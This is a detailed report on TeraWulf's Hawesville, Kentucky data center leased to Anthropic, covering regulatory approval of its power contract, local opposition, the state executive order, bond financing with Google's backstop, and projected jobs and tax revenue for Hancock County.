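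Commission staff sent Big Rivers two sets of questions, and the attorney general's office sent one. The answers were sworn, but they came from companies that wanted the contract approved. The docket lists no testimony from any party. On July 28, Big Rivers filed a joint motion asking for a decision on the existing record, and the PSC never held a hearing where lawyers could cross-examine witnesses.

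Byron Gary, an attorney with the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental legal group, criticized this lack of outside evidence. In an August 7 comment that he also filed for the nonprofit Kentuckians for the Commonwealth, he noted that neither TeraWulf nor Big Rivers had conducted an independent economic analysis (Niemeyer, 2026, *A data center developer says it is committing to Beshear’s data center*). Gary took no position on whether the PSC should approve the contract. His criticism was fair, because an independent expert might have questioned the companies about the contract's weak points, such as the lack of a charge for leaving early.

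### How the opposition reached Washington

On July 7, the day after TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease, Skibell wrote in E&E News that local pushback had "gotten Washington's attention". She was probably referring to Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican whose district includes Hancock County. Guthrie chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles federal legislation on data centers' power use. Three weeks earlier, E&E News had written about him in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026).

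Much of that pressure came from other counties. Daviess and Breckinridge, the counties on either side of Hancock, had passed one-year moratoriums on data center applications or construction. Meade County had voted down a proposal after 3,000 people signed a petition. For Hancock County, the reporters cited a Change.org petition that contrasted the smelter's "real, family-supporting jobs" with the data center, but didn't say how many people had signed it.

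Guthrie said it was fair for people to have concerns, but he praised the Hawesville project for the jobs and taxes it was expected to bring. He also opposed a national moratorium and asked the White House and the FBI to investigate whether China was behind some of the opposition to data centers.

There is no sign of foreign involvement in Hancock County, where the opponents quoted in news reports gave their names and came from towns in or near the county. Josh Levi, head of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, thought some foreign influence was possible but also acknowledged "organic opposition in communities."

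Guthrie was closer to the residents on electricity bills. His committee had discussed a draft Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to make large electricity users pay for the infrastructure built to serve them. He also wanted to write into law President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise with the same aim, which Big Rivers had signed.

### The public comment meeting of July 27

The Kentucky Public Service Commission called a public meeting on its own initiative on July 10, and later moved it from the Hawesville library to Hancock County High School in Lewisport. The commission specified that it would take no evidence there, though news reports generally called the meeting a hearing. Commissioners could consider residents' statements, but these did not count as sworn testimony.

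Before the hearing, the Hancock Clarion, the local newspaper, explained the rules in *PSC to hold public hearing on TeraWulf data center power agreement*. Sheri Mahan, an adviser at the PSC, told Tongate that each speaker would have three to seven minutes and that the commissioners would not answer questions. She added that the commission was willing to hear concerns about the data center itself, although the case was about the power contract. The newspaper also summarized the contract's main terms and told readers where to find the full text.

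All four commissioners attended. More than a dozen residents spoke, and none supported the project, according to WKMS's *With more data centers on the horizon, communities worry* (2026).

Gary Elder, 69, had worked at the smelter for 40 years before he retired in 2015. He told the commissioners that his latest monthly electricity bill was $440 and that his highest the year before was $569. He said he couldn't afford $1,000 or more on a retirement income. The average bill for Kenergy's customers was already more than $260 in July, up 39% in five years, while the average across Kentucky had risen about 21%.

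Jacob Hodge of Lewisport said that "none of us want this" and that residents had no chance to learn about the project before the land was sold. He was right about the timing, since even Johnny Roberts, the judge-executive who heads the county government, had learned the buyer's name only shortly before the sale. Hodge also doubted that the contract would protect customers because he believed rates had gone up elsewhere despite similar promises.

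Christie Compton, from Falls of Rough, outside the county, was expecting her first grandchild in November. She asked people to weigh the new revenue against what the area would be like for their children and grandchildren. She also urged residents of other counties to press their local councils, because "local government is the one that lets this stuff come in". That was good advice for places that still had a zoning decision to make, but Hancock County had none.

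TeraWulf's representatives attended but did not speak, partly because the PSC had called the meeting to hear from the public. The company also declined to comment to WKMS afterward. On August 5, nine days after the meeting, its chief executive, Paul Prager, told investors that Kentucky was attractive partly because of "constructive engagement" from state, utility and local stakeholders. That phrase fairly describes Roberts, but not the people who spoke at the meeting.

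### How much of the county was opposed

Speakers at a public meeting are rarely a fair sample, because people with complaints are more likely to come. The sign-in sheet, filed by the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026), has just over 60 entries, so most of the people who signed in probably did not speak, and their views are unknown.

The Kentucky Public Service Commission's online file of written comments, *View Public Comments for* (2026), does not show the proportion either, because it lists the agency's replies instead of the comments. By August 5 it had six replies to individuals and three to groups of unstated size. The commission later wrote that some commenters had supported the project for its jobs and tax revenue. Those comments were probably written, since no one spoke in favor at the meeting.

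Opponents clearly outnumbered supporters among those who spoke, but nobody has published a survey of the county. Hodge's "none of us" is therefore an overstatement. Roberts wrote to the state on August 13 that "we are excited" to welcome TeraWulf, which is also an overstatement if he meant the whole county.

Roberts supported the project after trying and failing to get the smelter restarted. In his letter he wrote that TeraWulf had "earned my confidence through their actions" and called the company professional and responsive. He was slightly more careful about its openness, writing that it "has appeared to demonstrate" transparency.

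The campus has good arguments in its favor, but no one made them at the July meeting. TeraWulf would put an idle industrial site and its power lines back into use, draw much less water than the smelter did, and bring new money to the cooperatives and schools.

The case against it is that most of those benefits were estimates from the company seeking approval, while residents would have to live with any mistakes. The smelter also had more than 600 employees, while the campus would have about 95 permanent TeraWulf employees and an unknown number from Anthropic. Elder came to accept parts of both arguments. After talking with Roberts, he told Niemeyer in late August that the data center "might not be a bad thing" because of the taxes. But he also said, "We know the good because they're showing it. We haven't seen the bad yet." He still worried about noise, pollution and bills.

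### The governor's executive order

Ten days after the meeting, on August 6, Governor Andy Beshear signed Executive Order 2026-494. He cited speculation about data centers and companies' talks with county governments. The issue was also becoming important in national politics. Camacho (2026), in *‘I was not briefed’*, reported that the Trump administration had announced a $100 billion data center campus near Paducah in late July without briefing Beshear, a Democrat who was considering a run for president.

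The Kentucky Association of Counties' *Beshear issues executive order establishing framework for data centers* summarizes the three commitments it requires from developers:

1. They must show that they can meet their energy needs without raising rates for existing customers, and avoid harming the environment.
2. They must pay their full share of state and local taxes, including those that fund schools.
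3. They must talk openly with local leaders and residents and answer their questions.

Developers must also send an energy plan to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet, the state's environmental agency. Beshear directed the cabinet to deny permits for data centers that would harm air quality, water supplies, wetlands or other natural resources. He directed the PSC to reject any utility's request to raise rates to recover costs caused by a data center. He said the order "doesn't say yes to any data center" and left that decision to local governments.

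Some experts questioned how much legal force the order had without a state law behind it. That doubt matters more for the PSC than for the cabinet, because the cabinet works for the governor, while the PSC is an independent agency that must apply the rate standards in state law. Angie Hatton, the PSC's chair, stood beside Beshear at the announcement and called the order "guidance".

Earlier in the year, the legislature had considered a stronger protection, House Bill 593, which would have required utilities to keep other customers from subsidizing data centers. The bill, sponsored by Representative Josh Bray, a Republican, passed the House but died in the Senate. Bray said it would have provided "far better oversight" and that he would have another bill ready for the first week of the 2027 session (Niemeyer, 2026, *Beshear issues executive order to protect against ‘harmful impacts’ of data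 centers*).

Senate President Robert Stivers, also a Republican, called the order "more political theater than public policy". He agreed that developers should pay for new infrastructure but wanted the legislature to set the rules. The Senate had let Bray's bill die months earlier, so Stivers was in a weak position to complain that the governor acted alone.

### TeraWulf's response

TeraWulf sent its Energy Plan to the cabinet on August 14 and filed a copy with the PSC. TeraWulf (2026) noted in the cover letter that commission staff had also asked for the plan at a conference on August 11. Staff requested the company's environmental studies at the same conference. The companies had asked two weeks earlier for a decision on the existing record, but staff added to it after hearing from residents, and the July meeting may have prompted them to do so.

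On energy costs, TeraWulf pointed to the contract and argued that it needed no changes. The company also promised to pay all the taxes it owed, which it would have to do anyway, and estimated that local governments would receive more than $22 million in the first full year of operation.

The evidence on TeraWulf's openness was mixed. The plan describes the February meeting, the hiring event and meetings with business groups, and includes Roberts's letter. It also lists three articles planned for the local newspaper in August, on demolition, county taxes and noise. WEKU's *Developer says KY data center with Anthropic ties meets new limits* (2026) reported that a second public meeting was due in September at the elementary school, but the PSC approved the contract before then. TeraWulf promised "full transparency", but four days later it filed its studies of contamination at the site under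 seal.

TeraWulf filed a supplemental Energy Plan on September 9, nearly three weeks after the PSC's decision. The PSC's case file lists no response from the cabinet to either plan. John Lyons, the cabinet's secretary, had said that the cabinet's reviews would help the PSC evaluate utilities' future requests. But the PSC ruled one week after TeraWulf filed its original plan, so any review by the cabinet probably had little influence on the decision.

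Permits give the cabinet more power over the campus. Its agencies had already approved the water withdrawal and construction in the floodplain, but TeraWulf had not yet applied for its air permit. The cabinet may have to decide whether to compare the campus's exhaust with the smelter's or with an idle site's. A ban on any harm to air quality could, if taken literally, block almost every data center with backup generators, so the cabinet will probably allow some emissions.

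### The PSC's decision

The PSC approved the contract on August 21. In the passage TeraWulf (2026) quotes, it concluded that the contract "contains adequate protections for existing customers", divides the risks appropriately and sets fair, just and reasonable rates. It also found that the contract gave TeraWulf no unreasonable advantage over other customers, mainly because the campus would pay the market and delivery costs of its own power.

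The commissioners treated the economic benefits as additional support for approval. They cited the reuse of an industrial site, the expected investment and at least 90 jobs, but noted that the local tax revenue was "not guaranteed". They also acknowledged residents' concerns about the environment and whether the economic benefits would last.

The Kentucky Public Service Commission (PSC) attached only modest conditions to its approval of the contract. Big Rivers had to file the contract within 20 days, and the cooperatives must get the PSC's approval before changing it. The order came closest to addressing residents' environmental concerns by requiring TeraWulf to file its noise study and air modeling, but it set no limit on noise or emissions.

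None of the conditions changed the contract's terms. The PSC could probably have required changes before approving it, such as a firm rule that the campus loses power before homes do in an emergency. It had some leverage, because TeraWulf had told it that financing depended on the order. But no party to the case had filed testimony asking for such changes.

TeraWulf wrote on X that the decision "validates how responsible large-scale data infrastructure can be developed". That overstates it. The PSC judged a power contract and had no authority over several of the matters that residents cared about most:

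| Question | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the power contract is reasonable | PSC | Approved August 21 |
| Whether the land can hold a data center | Local government, through zoning | No rezoning needed |
| Use of well water and building in the floodplain | Energy and Environment Cabinet | Approved by August 14 |
| Exhaust from generators | Energy and Environment Cabinet | TeraWulf had not applied by August 14 |
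| A legal limit on noise | County, city or state | No limit in August |
| Future increases in electricity rates | PSC | Decided when a utility asks for one |

The county had no rezoning to vote on, but it could have tried to delay the campus with a construction moratorium. However, its officials supported the project, and TeraWulf, which already owned the land, could have challenged a moratorium in court.

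### Developments after the decision

Kentucky law gives a party 20 days to ask the PSC for a rehearing and 30 days to challenge an order in court. The PSC's case file lists no rehearing request or appeal, but its latest entry is from September 9, before either deadline had passed. If nobody has filed since, TeraWulf has the final order it wanted for its lenders. The attorney general's office was the only party with an obvious reason to appeal, and it had supported a faster decision. Residents had no right to ask for a rehearing because they had not joined the case.

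On August 26, five days after approving the contract, the PSC opened a statewide investigation into the affordability of electric and gas service. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked for it, according to the Kentucky Resources Council's *Kentucky Public Service Commission Opens Investigation into Utility Affordability* (2026). In Case No. 2026-00185, the PSC will examine why utility costs are rising and what it, utilities and legislators could do in response. The investigation does not reopen the Hawesville contract, but it does address Elder's broader complaint that his bills were already too high.

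After the decision, WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf’s Hancock County data center* (2026) reported that local governments elsewhere in Kentucky were still responding to data center proposals with moratoriums. Hancock County does not appear to have adopted one. County officials could still try to set a noise limit before the first computers start in 2027.

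## Anthropic's lease and the money to build, July to December 2026

When the PSC approved the power contract in August, TeraWulf had a tenant for the campus but still had to raise most of the money to build it. By early December it was preparing to borrow about $5 billion, nearly as much as the company's stock market value a month earlier. TeraWulf plans to repay the debt from Anthropic's rent. Google has agreed to protect lenders if Anthropic defaults, but only once the buildings are finished.

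### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

TeraWulf announced on July 6 that its subsidiary Raylan Data had leased 401 MW of computing capacity to Anthropic for 20 years, for about $19 billion in total. Each of the three buildings appears to have its own lease. Anthropic can renew twice, for five years each time, so it could stay until about 2058.

Anthropic's rent averages $950 million a year over 20 years, or about $197 per kilowatt per month for 401,000 kW. Data Center Frontier put the contracted revenue of TeraWulf's former project in Abernathy, Texas, at $9.5 billion over 25 years for 168 MW, or about $188 per kilowatt per month. Anthropic's rent is therefore about 5% higher.

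The actual rent will vary from year to year, because it starts as TeraWulf delivers each part of the campus and then rises under the lease's escalators. If it rose by 3% a year, for example, it would begin at about $707 million a year, or $147 per kilowatt-month, and reach $1.24 billion in the last year. The rent would then protect lenders least in the early years, when TeraWulf owes them the most.

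Data Center Frontier's account of the lease doesn't mention penalties for late delivery or a right to terminate early. Many leases for buildings that don't exist yet let the tenant cancel if the landlord is very late. Such a clause would matter a great deal to the lenders here, because they would have financed buildings designed for one customer.

It is also uncertain who pays for the electricity. Justified DataPower owes the cooperatives for the power, but landlords of large data centers usually charge the tenant for power on top of the rent. If the rent had to cover power, the calculated bill of $233 million a year would take about a quarter of the average rent, and TeraWulf would carry the risk of higher market prices.

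A forecast by the investment bank William Blair suggests that Anthropic will pay for Hawesville's electricity. *TeraWulf Inc Research Initiation* estimates that TeraWulf will earn $1,333 million in 2028 before interest, tax and depreciation. Its Lake Mariner campus should bring in about $700 million in rent that year and Hawesville perhaps $600 million to $800 million. All the company's operating costs would then total at most about $170 million, which is probably less than Hawesville's electricity alone would cost. The forecast may include income from other sites, so this is only weak evidence.

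TeraWulf will supply the buildings, the substation, the cooling and the backup power. Anthropic will supply the computers, which might cost roughly $10 billion, or $25 million per megawatt, and will have to finance them separately. If TeraWulf defaulted on its loans, its lenders probably couldn't seize the computers, so their security would be the buildings, the land and the leases.

### Why the cost rose

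In June, TeraWulf estimated that a campus with about 370 MW of computing would cost $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion. By November, the estimate was $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion for 401 MW (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*). On its earnings call that month, TeraWulf gave a slightly wider range of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt (Griffin, 2026, *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Lake Mariner is costing about $8.9 million per megawatt.

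In December the Financial Times reported that TeraWulf planned to raise about $5 billion in bonds and add about $1 billion of its own equity (summarized in Faisal 2026, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*).

| Date | Total | Computing capacity | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, construction estimate | $3.5–4.0 billion | 370 MW | $9.5–10.8 million |
| November 2026, construction estimate | $4.0–4.8 billion | 401 MW | $10–12 million |
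| December 2026, money to be raised | $6.0 billion | 401 MW | $15 million |

The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a bond sale usually raises more than the cost of construction. The borrower has to pay interest before any rent comes in, and lenders often want several months of payments held in reserve. Faisal said the money would cover the three buildings and their power infrastructure but didn't divide it between construction and financing.

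The table below gives a rough division. It starts from the midpoint of the June estimate and uses the midpoint of TeraWulf's November range, $11 million per megawatt. The other assumptions are 7% interest for 18 months, a reserve equal to six months' interest, and fees of 1.5%.

| Part of the $6.0 billion | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| June construction estimate | $3.75 billion |
| 31 MW of added capacity | $0.34 billion |
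| Higher cost per megawatt | $0.32 billion |
| Interest during construction | $0.53 billion |
| Reserve and fees | $0.25 billion |
| Remainder | $0.81 billion |

On these assumptions, construction accounts for about $660 million of the $2.25 billion increase, and about half of that $660 million pays for extra capacity. Financing accounts for somewhat more than construction. The remainder may include the site purchase and a contingency for overruns. It could also mean that TeraWulf now expects to spend near or above the top of its November range.

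Faisal described the plan as having grown from about $3.5 billion of debt, but that figure covered only the first phases, so comparing it with the $5 billion for the whole campus exaggerates the increase.

### TeraWulf's own money

TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, said in November that the company already had the equity its plan required. In April it sold 54.51 million shares at $19 each, raising about $1.04 billion, according to *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 智东西. The money was for repaying a bridge loan, buying other sites and general expenses, as well as for Hawesville. TeraWulf is also due to receive about $530 million by April 2027 from the sale of its share in Abernathy.

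In March 2026, TeraWulf arranged a 364-day bridge loan of up to $500 million to fund Hawesville until it could arrange longer-term financing. According to Boardroom Alpha, a website that republishes securities filings, the borrower is Raylan Data LLC and the real estate guarantor is Justified DataPower, which owns the land. Any unpaid balance will be due around March 2027, which is one reason for TeraWulf not to wait long for better bond prices.

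Selling more shares would now be expensive. TeraWulf's stock closed at $11.70 on November 4, which was 38% below the April price and valued the company at about $5.84 billion. At that price, raising another $1 billion would take about 85 million new shares, or 17% of those already outstanding. Moadel (2026) reported in *TeraWulf Jumps 8% as CEO Says Power Demand Remains 'Extremely Strong'* that Prager pledged in October not to dilute shareholders. To keep that pledge if costs rise again, TeraWulf would have to find the extra money elsewhere, probably by borrowing.

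TeraWulf's current revenue would not cover the interest on $5 billion of debt. Revenue in the third quarter was $76.2 million, an annual rate of about $305 million, while interest at 7% would be $350 million a year. Net income included a gain of about $728 million on warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). The gain brought in no cash and probably reflects the fall in TeraWulf's share price, which reduces the company's liability for the warrants.

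Rent from Lake Mariner is growing quickly, but TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion for that campus in October 2025 at 7.75%. It must pay about $248 million a year in interest on that debt before it can use the rent elsewhere.

TeraWulf may also have to buy out Century Aluminum's 6.8% stake, probably in late 2028. TeraWulf put the total cost of acquiring the site at $301.9 million, including the $200 million in cash, so it valued the stake at no more than about $102 million, far less than Century did. The later lease should have made the stake more valuable. According to TeraWulf (2026), Century does not have to contribute capital unless the stake is still unredeemed 30 days after the first anniversary of operations.

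### The bond sale

TeraWulf had not priced the bonds as of December 4. The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026) reported that the sale was expected to launch within days. Morgan Stanley is to lead it. High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower more likely to default. The agencies had not yet rated these bonds.

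Two earlier bond sales suggest what borrowing might cost. Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025) reported that investors placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion Lake Mariner bonds, which also had Google's support. Moody's and Fitch rated them Ba2 and BB, two steps below investment grade. The Abernathy project borrowed $1.3 billion at 7.25% in December 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha.

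Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's chief financial officer, said it was too early to discuss pricing but that initial investor feedback was positive. He noted that the first project bond now yields about 7%, down from 7.75% originally. That suggests investors have become more comfortable with Lake Mariner, but much of that campus is already built and earning rent, unlike Hawesville. Faisal also reported that investors have become more selective about AI debt, which is raising borrowing costs across the industry.

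Each extra percentage point on the interest rate would add $50 million a year to interest costs. At 7%, interest would equal about half of a first-year rent of $707 million. At 9%, it would equal 64%, and the rent could still cover it if Anthropic pays for its own power.

Repaying the principal is harder. If TeraWulf repaid $5 billion evenly over 20 years at 7.5%, it would pay about $490 million a year, or $9.8 billion in total, against $19 billion in rent. But the Lake Mariner and Abernathy bonds both come due in 2030, about five years after they were sold. If the Hawesville bonds have a similar term, TeraWulf will probably have to refinance most of that debt around 2031 or 2032, at whatever interest rate lenders then charge on a building leased to Anthropic.

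### How Google's backstop works

TeraWulf announced on November 4 that Google had signed three credit support agreements covering Anthropic's leases. If Anthropic defaults after a lease has begun, Google must either take over the lease or make a termination payment that reduces the debt.

Google's backstop for each building starts when the last data hall (a large room that holds computers) under that building's lease reaches its commencement date. One building could therefore be covered while another is still under construction. TeraWulf expects to deliver the halls from late 2027 through the second quarter of 2028. Faisal wrote that the backstop starts once the last hall is running, which could be read as the last hall on the whole campus, but Moadel's description of the three agreements is more precise.

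Google's backstop ends once Anthropic has held a strong investment-grade credit rating for three months. TeraWulf expects that to happen in 2028, when it also expects to finish the campus. Google might therefore support some of the leases for only a few months. If the rating came early enough, support for the last building might hardly be needed.

Anthropic would then be a safer tenant, but lenders would depend on it alone for most of the 20 years. Neither Griffin nor Faisal mentions any provision for restoring Google's support if Anthropic's rating later fell. A company can lose an investment-grade rating quickly, and a three-month test gives lenders little evidence of how Anthropic will do in the 2030s.

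Faisal reported that Anthropic and TeraWulf both pay Google for the backstop. According to Griffin, TeraWulf can recover the cost from Anthropic, so Anthropic probably bears most or all of it. At Lake Mariner, Google instead received warrants to buy about 14% of TeraWulf for almost nothing. The Hawesville arrangement is better for TeraWulf's shareholders because it doesn't dilute their ownership.

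The share price is only weak evidence of how much investors value the backstop. On the day of the announcement, TeraWulf was down 4% in afternoon trading, while its competitors IREN and Cipher Digital were down 9% and 18%. TeraWulf closed down 6.6%. Moadel suggested that Google's support might have softened TeraWulf's fall. But Texas's governor-elect had promised a moratorium on data centers, and IREN and Cipher planned all their new projects in Texas. That could explain the difference just as well.

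### If TeraWulf can't finish the campus

Lenders have the least protection before the buildings open, when they will have put in up to $5 billion but Anthropic won't owe rent and Google won't owe anything. At 7%, interest on the bonds would be about $29 million a month, so a six-month delay would cost $175 million in interest alone.

TeraWulf says much of the uncertainty is already gone. In November it reported that the engineering drawings were about 90% complete and that it was more than 80% finished arranging the equipment that takes longest to arrive, such as transformers. It expected to finish both by the end of the year. The contract with Fluor also includes cost and schedule protections, but the two companies were still setting the guaranteed maximum price in November. Until they agree on it for all the work, TeraWulf and its lenders could have to pay for much of any overrun, and a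 10% overrun would be about $440 million.

If TeraWulf ran out of money, its lenders would have a strong reason to finish the campus. Anthropic's leases are worth far more than a half-built data center, and the land cost only $200 million in cash before there was a tenant. TeraWulf intends to borrow at the project level, which normally lets lenders take over the project company if it defaults. They could then keep Fluor building under a new owner. For this to work, they would need the power contract as well as the buildings, and Anthropic would have to wait.

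The outcome would be worse if Anthropic also wanted to leave. Lenders would then have to choose between spending more on a campus with no tenant and selling it unfinished at a large loss. Some analysts have called TeraWulf's unfinished data centers stranded assets, meaning investments that can no longer earn back their cost. Prager replied that most critics misunderstand the order in which a developer builds, according to Moadel (2026), in *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*. At Hawesville, TeraWulf is in a much stronger position than a developer that builds before finding a tenant, because it secured the grid connection first, then a tenant, and only afterward sought most of the construction money.

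### If Anthropic or demand for computing falters

Anthropic looks far more able to pay the rent than it did in July. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19 and raised about $81 billion, more than four times the rent for the full 20 years, in the largest initial public offering on record. But Anthropic has many other uses for the money. In 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, and the computers for Hawesville alone might cost another $10 billion. The investment firm Blackstone has told investors that Anthropic may not get an investment-grade rating straight after listing. If the rating comes later than 2028, Google's backstop would last longer.

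If Anthropic defaulted while the backstop was in force, lenders would be well protected, but the effect on Hawesville would depend on what Google did. If Google took over a lease, it would probably keep the building in use, since it has its own AI services to run. If it made a termination payment instead, the debt would shrink but the building might sit empty. The campus's owner would still owe the cooperatives their fixed charges, but without rent it might not be able to pay them for long.

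The most serious risk is a broad fall in demand for computing, because Anthropic might struggle just as other possible tenants disappeared. Jed Dorsheimer, William Blair's analyst, argues that "power is the constraint on AI compute", and Prager has called demand for power extremely strong. If they are right, another company would want the buildings soon after Anthropic left. But that depends on a shortage of power, which could ease if AI companies need fewer data centers than developers are building or if much more power becomes available.

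If TeraWulf had to find a new tenant at half the average rent, or about $99 per kilowatt-month, the campus would bring in $475 million a year. That is slightly less than the $490 million a year it would need to repay the bonds over 20 years, so the owner would default or have to renegotiate. The buildings would probably stay open, because closing them would bring in no rent at all. The lenders could accept a loss, and a new owner with less debt could charge lower rent and still make money.

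Century could save cash by shutting the smelter when power became expensive. A finished data center, by contrast, costs relatively little to keep open if its tenant pays for power, so its owner has good reason to accept almost any rent. The campus would probably close only if nobody wanted to run computers there even at a very low rent, or if the buildings became too outdated to adapt.

The campus's cooling and electrical equipment could become outdated well before 2048. If computers last about five years, Anthropic will replace them roughly three times during the lease, and each new generation may need different cooling or heavier electrical equipment. The power contract's initial term ends about five years before the lease does.

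## Jobs and tax revenue for Hancock County, 2022 to 2028 and beyond

Hancock County lost more than 600 jobs and at least $850,000 a year in county revenue when the smelter closed in 2022. The campus should bring in far more tax than that, mostly for the schools, but only about 95 permanent TeraWulf jobs. The job forecast is fairly solid, but the tax forecast is less certain, partly because Kentucky hasn't settled how it will tax data centers.

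### What the county lost in 2022

Century was the county's second-largest employer. Of the 628 workers it laid off, 504 belonged to the United Steelworkers union, according to Givens in *Century Aluminum will layoff 628, curtail operations up to a year*. The company kept about 20 people to maintain the plant for a restart.

Johnny Roberts, the county judge-executive, estimated that Century had generated at least $850,000 a year for county government. Much of this probably came from the occupational tax on wages earned in the county. Mike Baker of the county's industrial foundation put the rate at 1.6% in AL Circle's *Century Aluminum shutdown to put Hawesville at revenue loss besides creating unemployment*. At that rate, $850,000 would come from a payroll of about $53 million, or $85,000 per worker. Average pay was lower if Roberts's figure also included property tax.

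Many of those wages went to workers who lived in other counties. In 2015, when the smelter had 565 employees, WKMS reported an estimate that about 200 lived in Hancock County and another 200 in neighboring Daviess County. The US Department of Labor later awarded $1.8 million for training and job services across seven counties, or less than $3,000 for each worker Century laid off.

Losing $850,000 was serious for a county with Hancock's tax base, but it didn't cause an immediate deficit. The county collected $6.6 million in taxes and $11.2 million in total receipts in the year to June 2023, according to the Kentucky Auditor of Public Accounts' *Report of the Audit of the Hancock County Fiscal Court*. (The fiscal court is the county's governing body.) The county's general fund grew by about $1.6 million that year, to $8.2 million.

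The schools' loss is harder to measure. Century still owned the plant and owed property tax on it, although the company's $159.4 million write-down of the plant gave it grounds to seek a lower assessment. State law exempts energy used in manufacturing from the 3% school tax on electricity, so the district probably collected little of that tax from the smelter.

### Jobs at the campus

TeraWulf expects 800 to 1,000 construction jobs. After that, it plans to employ 95 people full time to run the campus. It gave the PSC this breakdown in June:

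| Role | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Operators | 40 |
| Relief operators | 16 |
| Operations and maintenance technicians | 15 |
| IT technicians | 7 |
| Facilities staff | 5 |
| Security staff | 4 |
| Building supervisors | 2 |
| Operations manager, maintenance coordinator, engineer, safety professional, site administrator and HR representative | 6 (one each) |
| **Total** | **95** |

Commission staff had also asked for salary ranges. TeraWulf replied only that pay would match "market and industry standards".

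Anthropic will have its own employees at the site but hasn't published a number. Based on its experience at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf expected that the tenant might need up to as many people as TeraWulf does, though it said the number "can vary". The likely range for permanent jobs is therefore 95 to 190, or 15% to 30% of the number Century laid off.

The next table shows estimates of the occupational tax the county would collect from these jobs. They are based on every worker earning the smelter's estimated average of $85,000, which may be too high for some of the campus jobs.

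| | Jobs | Annual payroll | Occupational tax at 1.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter, 2022 | 628 | $53 million | $850,000 |
| Campus, construction | 800–1,000 | $68–85 million | $1.1–1.4 million |
| Campus, TeraWulf staff only | 95 | $8 million | $130,000 |
| Campus, with an equal number of tenant staff | 190 | $16 million | $260,000 |

Construction could briefly bring in more occupational tax than the smelter did. But TeraWulf expects to deliver the last computer halls in the second quarter of 2028, and the county's revenue from wages would then fall well below its old level.

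Some evidence supports the construction forecast. TeraWulf's Nazar Khan told the attorney general that Lake Mariner had filled more than 1,000 construction and skilled roles. But the number of roles filled over several years can be much larger than the number of people on site at once, so the table's construction payroll is probably near the top of the range.

The Hawesville campus will create jobs mainly in construction, although *Data Centers in Kentucky* (2026), the Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission's report for state legislators, describes data centers as a significant opportunity for job creation. Building and equipping the campus will cost about $14 billion, or more than $70 million per permanent job even with 190 employees.

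### Local hiring and training

TeraWulf has not guaranteed that any of these jobs will go to local people. When the attorney general's office asked what assurances it would give, Khan said the company would continue to prioritize local and regional labor "to the extent practicable".

TeraWulf has done some recruiting in the area. It held a hiring event in February and an event for contractors in March, which drew more than 35 companies, including more than 20 that TeraWulf described as local. It also planned to sponsor a table at the county career fair on October 22. It has not reported how many people or firms it hired through these events. The February event probably led to few immediate hires, because the company had little work to offer then.

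Training may help more. TeraWulf met Owensboro Community & Technical College on February 7, five days after buying the site, and four days later they were exchanging a draft curriculum in industrial, mechanical and electrical skills. They plan to offer the training through KCTCS-TRAINS, a state program for courses designed around an employer's needs. TeraWulf's account doesn't include a start date or the number of places. The first computers are due to start in September 2027, so the course would need to begin by about early 2027 to train the first operators.

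Former smelter workers should be good candidates for some of these jobs, since the smelter also needed people who could maintain heavy electrical equipment. TeraWulf says it rehired and retrained former employees of the coal plant at Lake Mariner. But by late 2027 the Hawesville workers will have been away from the smelter for five years, and many will have retired or found other work.

The county had little opportunity to demand a hiring commitment because there was no local incentive package to attach conditions to. "We didn't recruit this company," Roberts told the Hancock Clarion. Kentucky had more leverage in 2018, when Century restarted three potlines and planned to rehire 300 people. The state preliminarily approved up to $5.5 million in performance-based tax incentives, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Economic Development.

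### TeraWulf's tax forecast

TeraWulf told the Hancock Clarion in July that Anthropic's $19 billion in rent is not a direct investment in the community. The taxes are a much smaller sum, and TeraWulf estimated them in its August Energy Plan. The table multiplies its annual figures by the 20 years of the lease:

| Tax | Who receives it | Per year | Over 20 years, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on electricity | Schools | $7 million | $140 million |
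| Local property taxes | Schools, county, health district and library district | $15 million | $300 million |
| 6% sales tax on electricity | State | $14 million | $280 million |
| **Total** | | **$36 million** | **$720 million** |

TeraWulf also forecast "more than $1 billion" in state and local taxes over the same 20 years. Its annual figures add up to about $280 million less than that, a gap of $14 million a year.

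State property and income taxes could make up the difference. TeraWulf expects to pay both but said they were too hard to estimate individually. Kentucky's general state property tax on business equipment is 45 cents per $100 of value. If Anthropic's computers cost $10 billion and were worth $6 billion on average as they aged, that tax alone would be $27 million a year. The $1 billion total is plausible, then, but most of the extra money would go to the state. The local share in TeraWulf's figures is $22 million a year, or $440 million over 20 years if that amount stayed the same.

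The $15 million for local property taxes looks low compared with the investment. It is less than 0.4% of the $4 billion TeraWulf expected to spend, and about 0.1% of the $14 billion total including computers. Kentucky homeowners typically pay around 0.8% of their home's value each year, most of it to local governments and schools.

TeraWulf's $15 million figure may cover only its own property, not Anthropic's computers. TeraWulf may also expect the assessor to value its specialized buildings at much less than they cost. If the figure excludes the computers, even a local tax rate of 0.5% would bring in another $50 million in their first year. But TeraWulf was trying to show the state how much the county would gain, so it had little reason to omit such a large sum unless it doubted the county would collect it. A breakdown of the $15 million by owner and type of property would settle the question.

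### How depreciation would change the revenue

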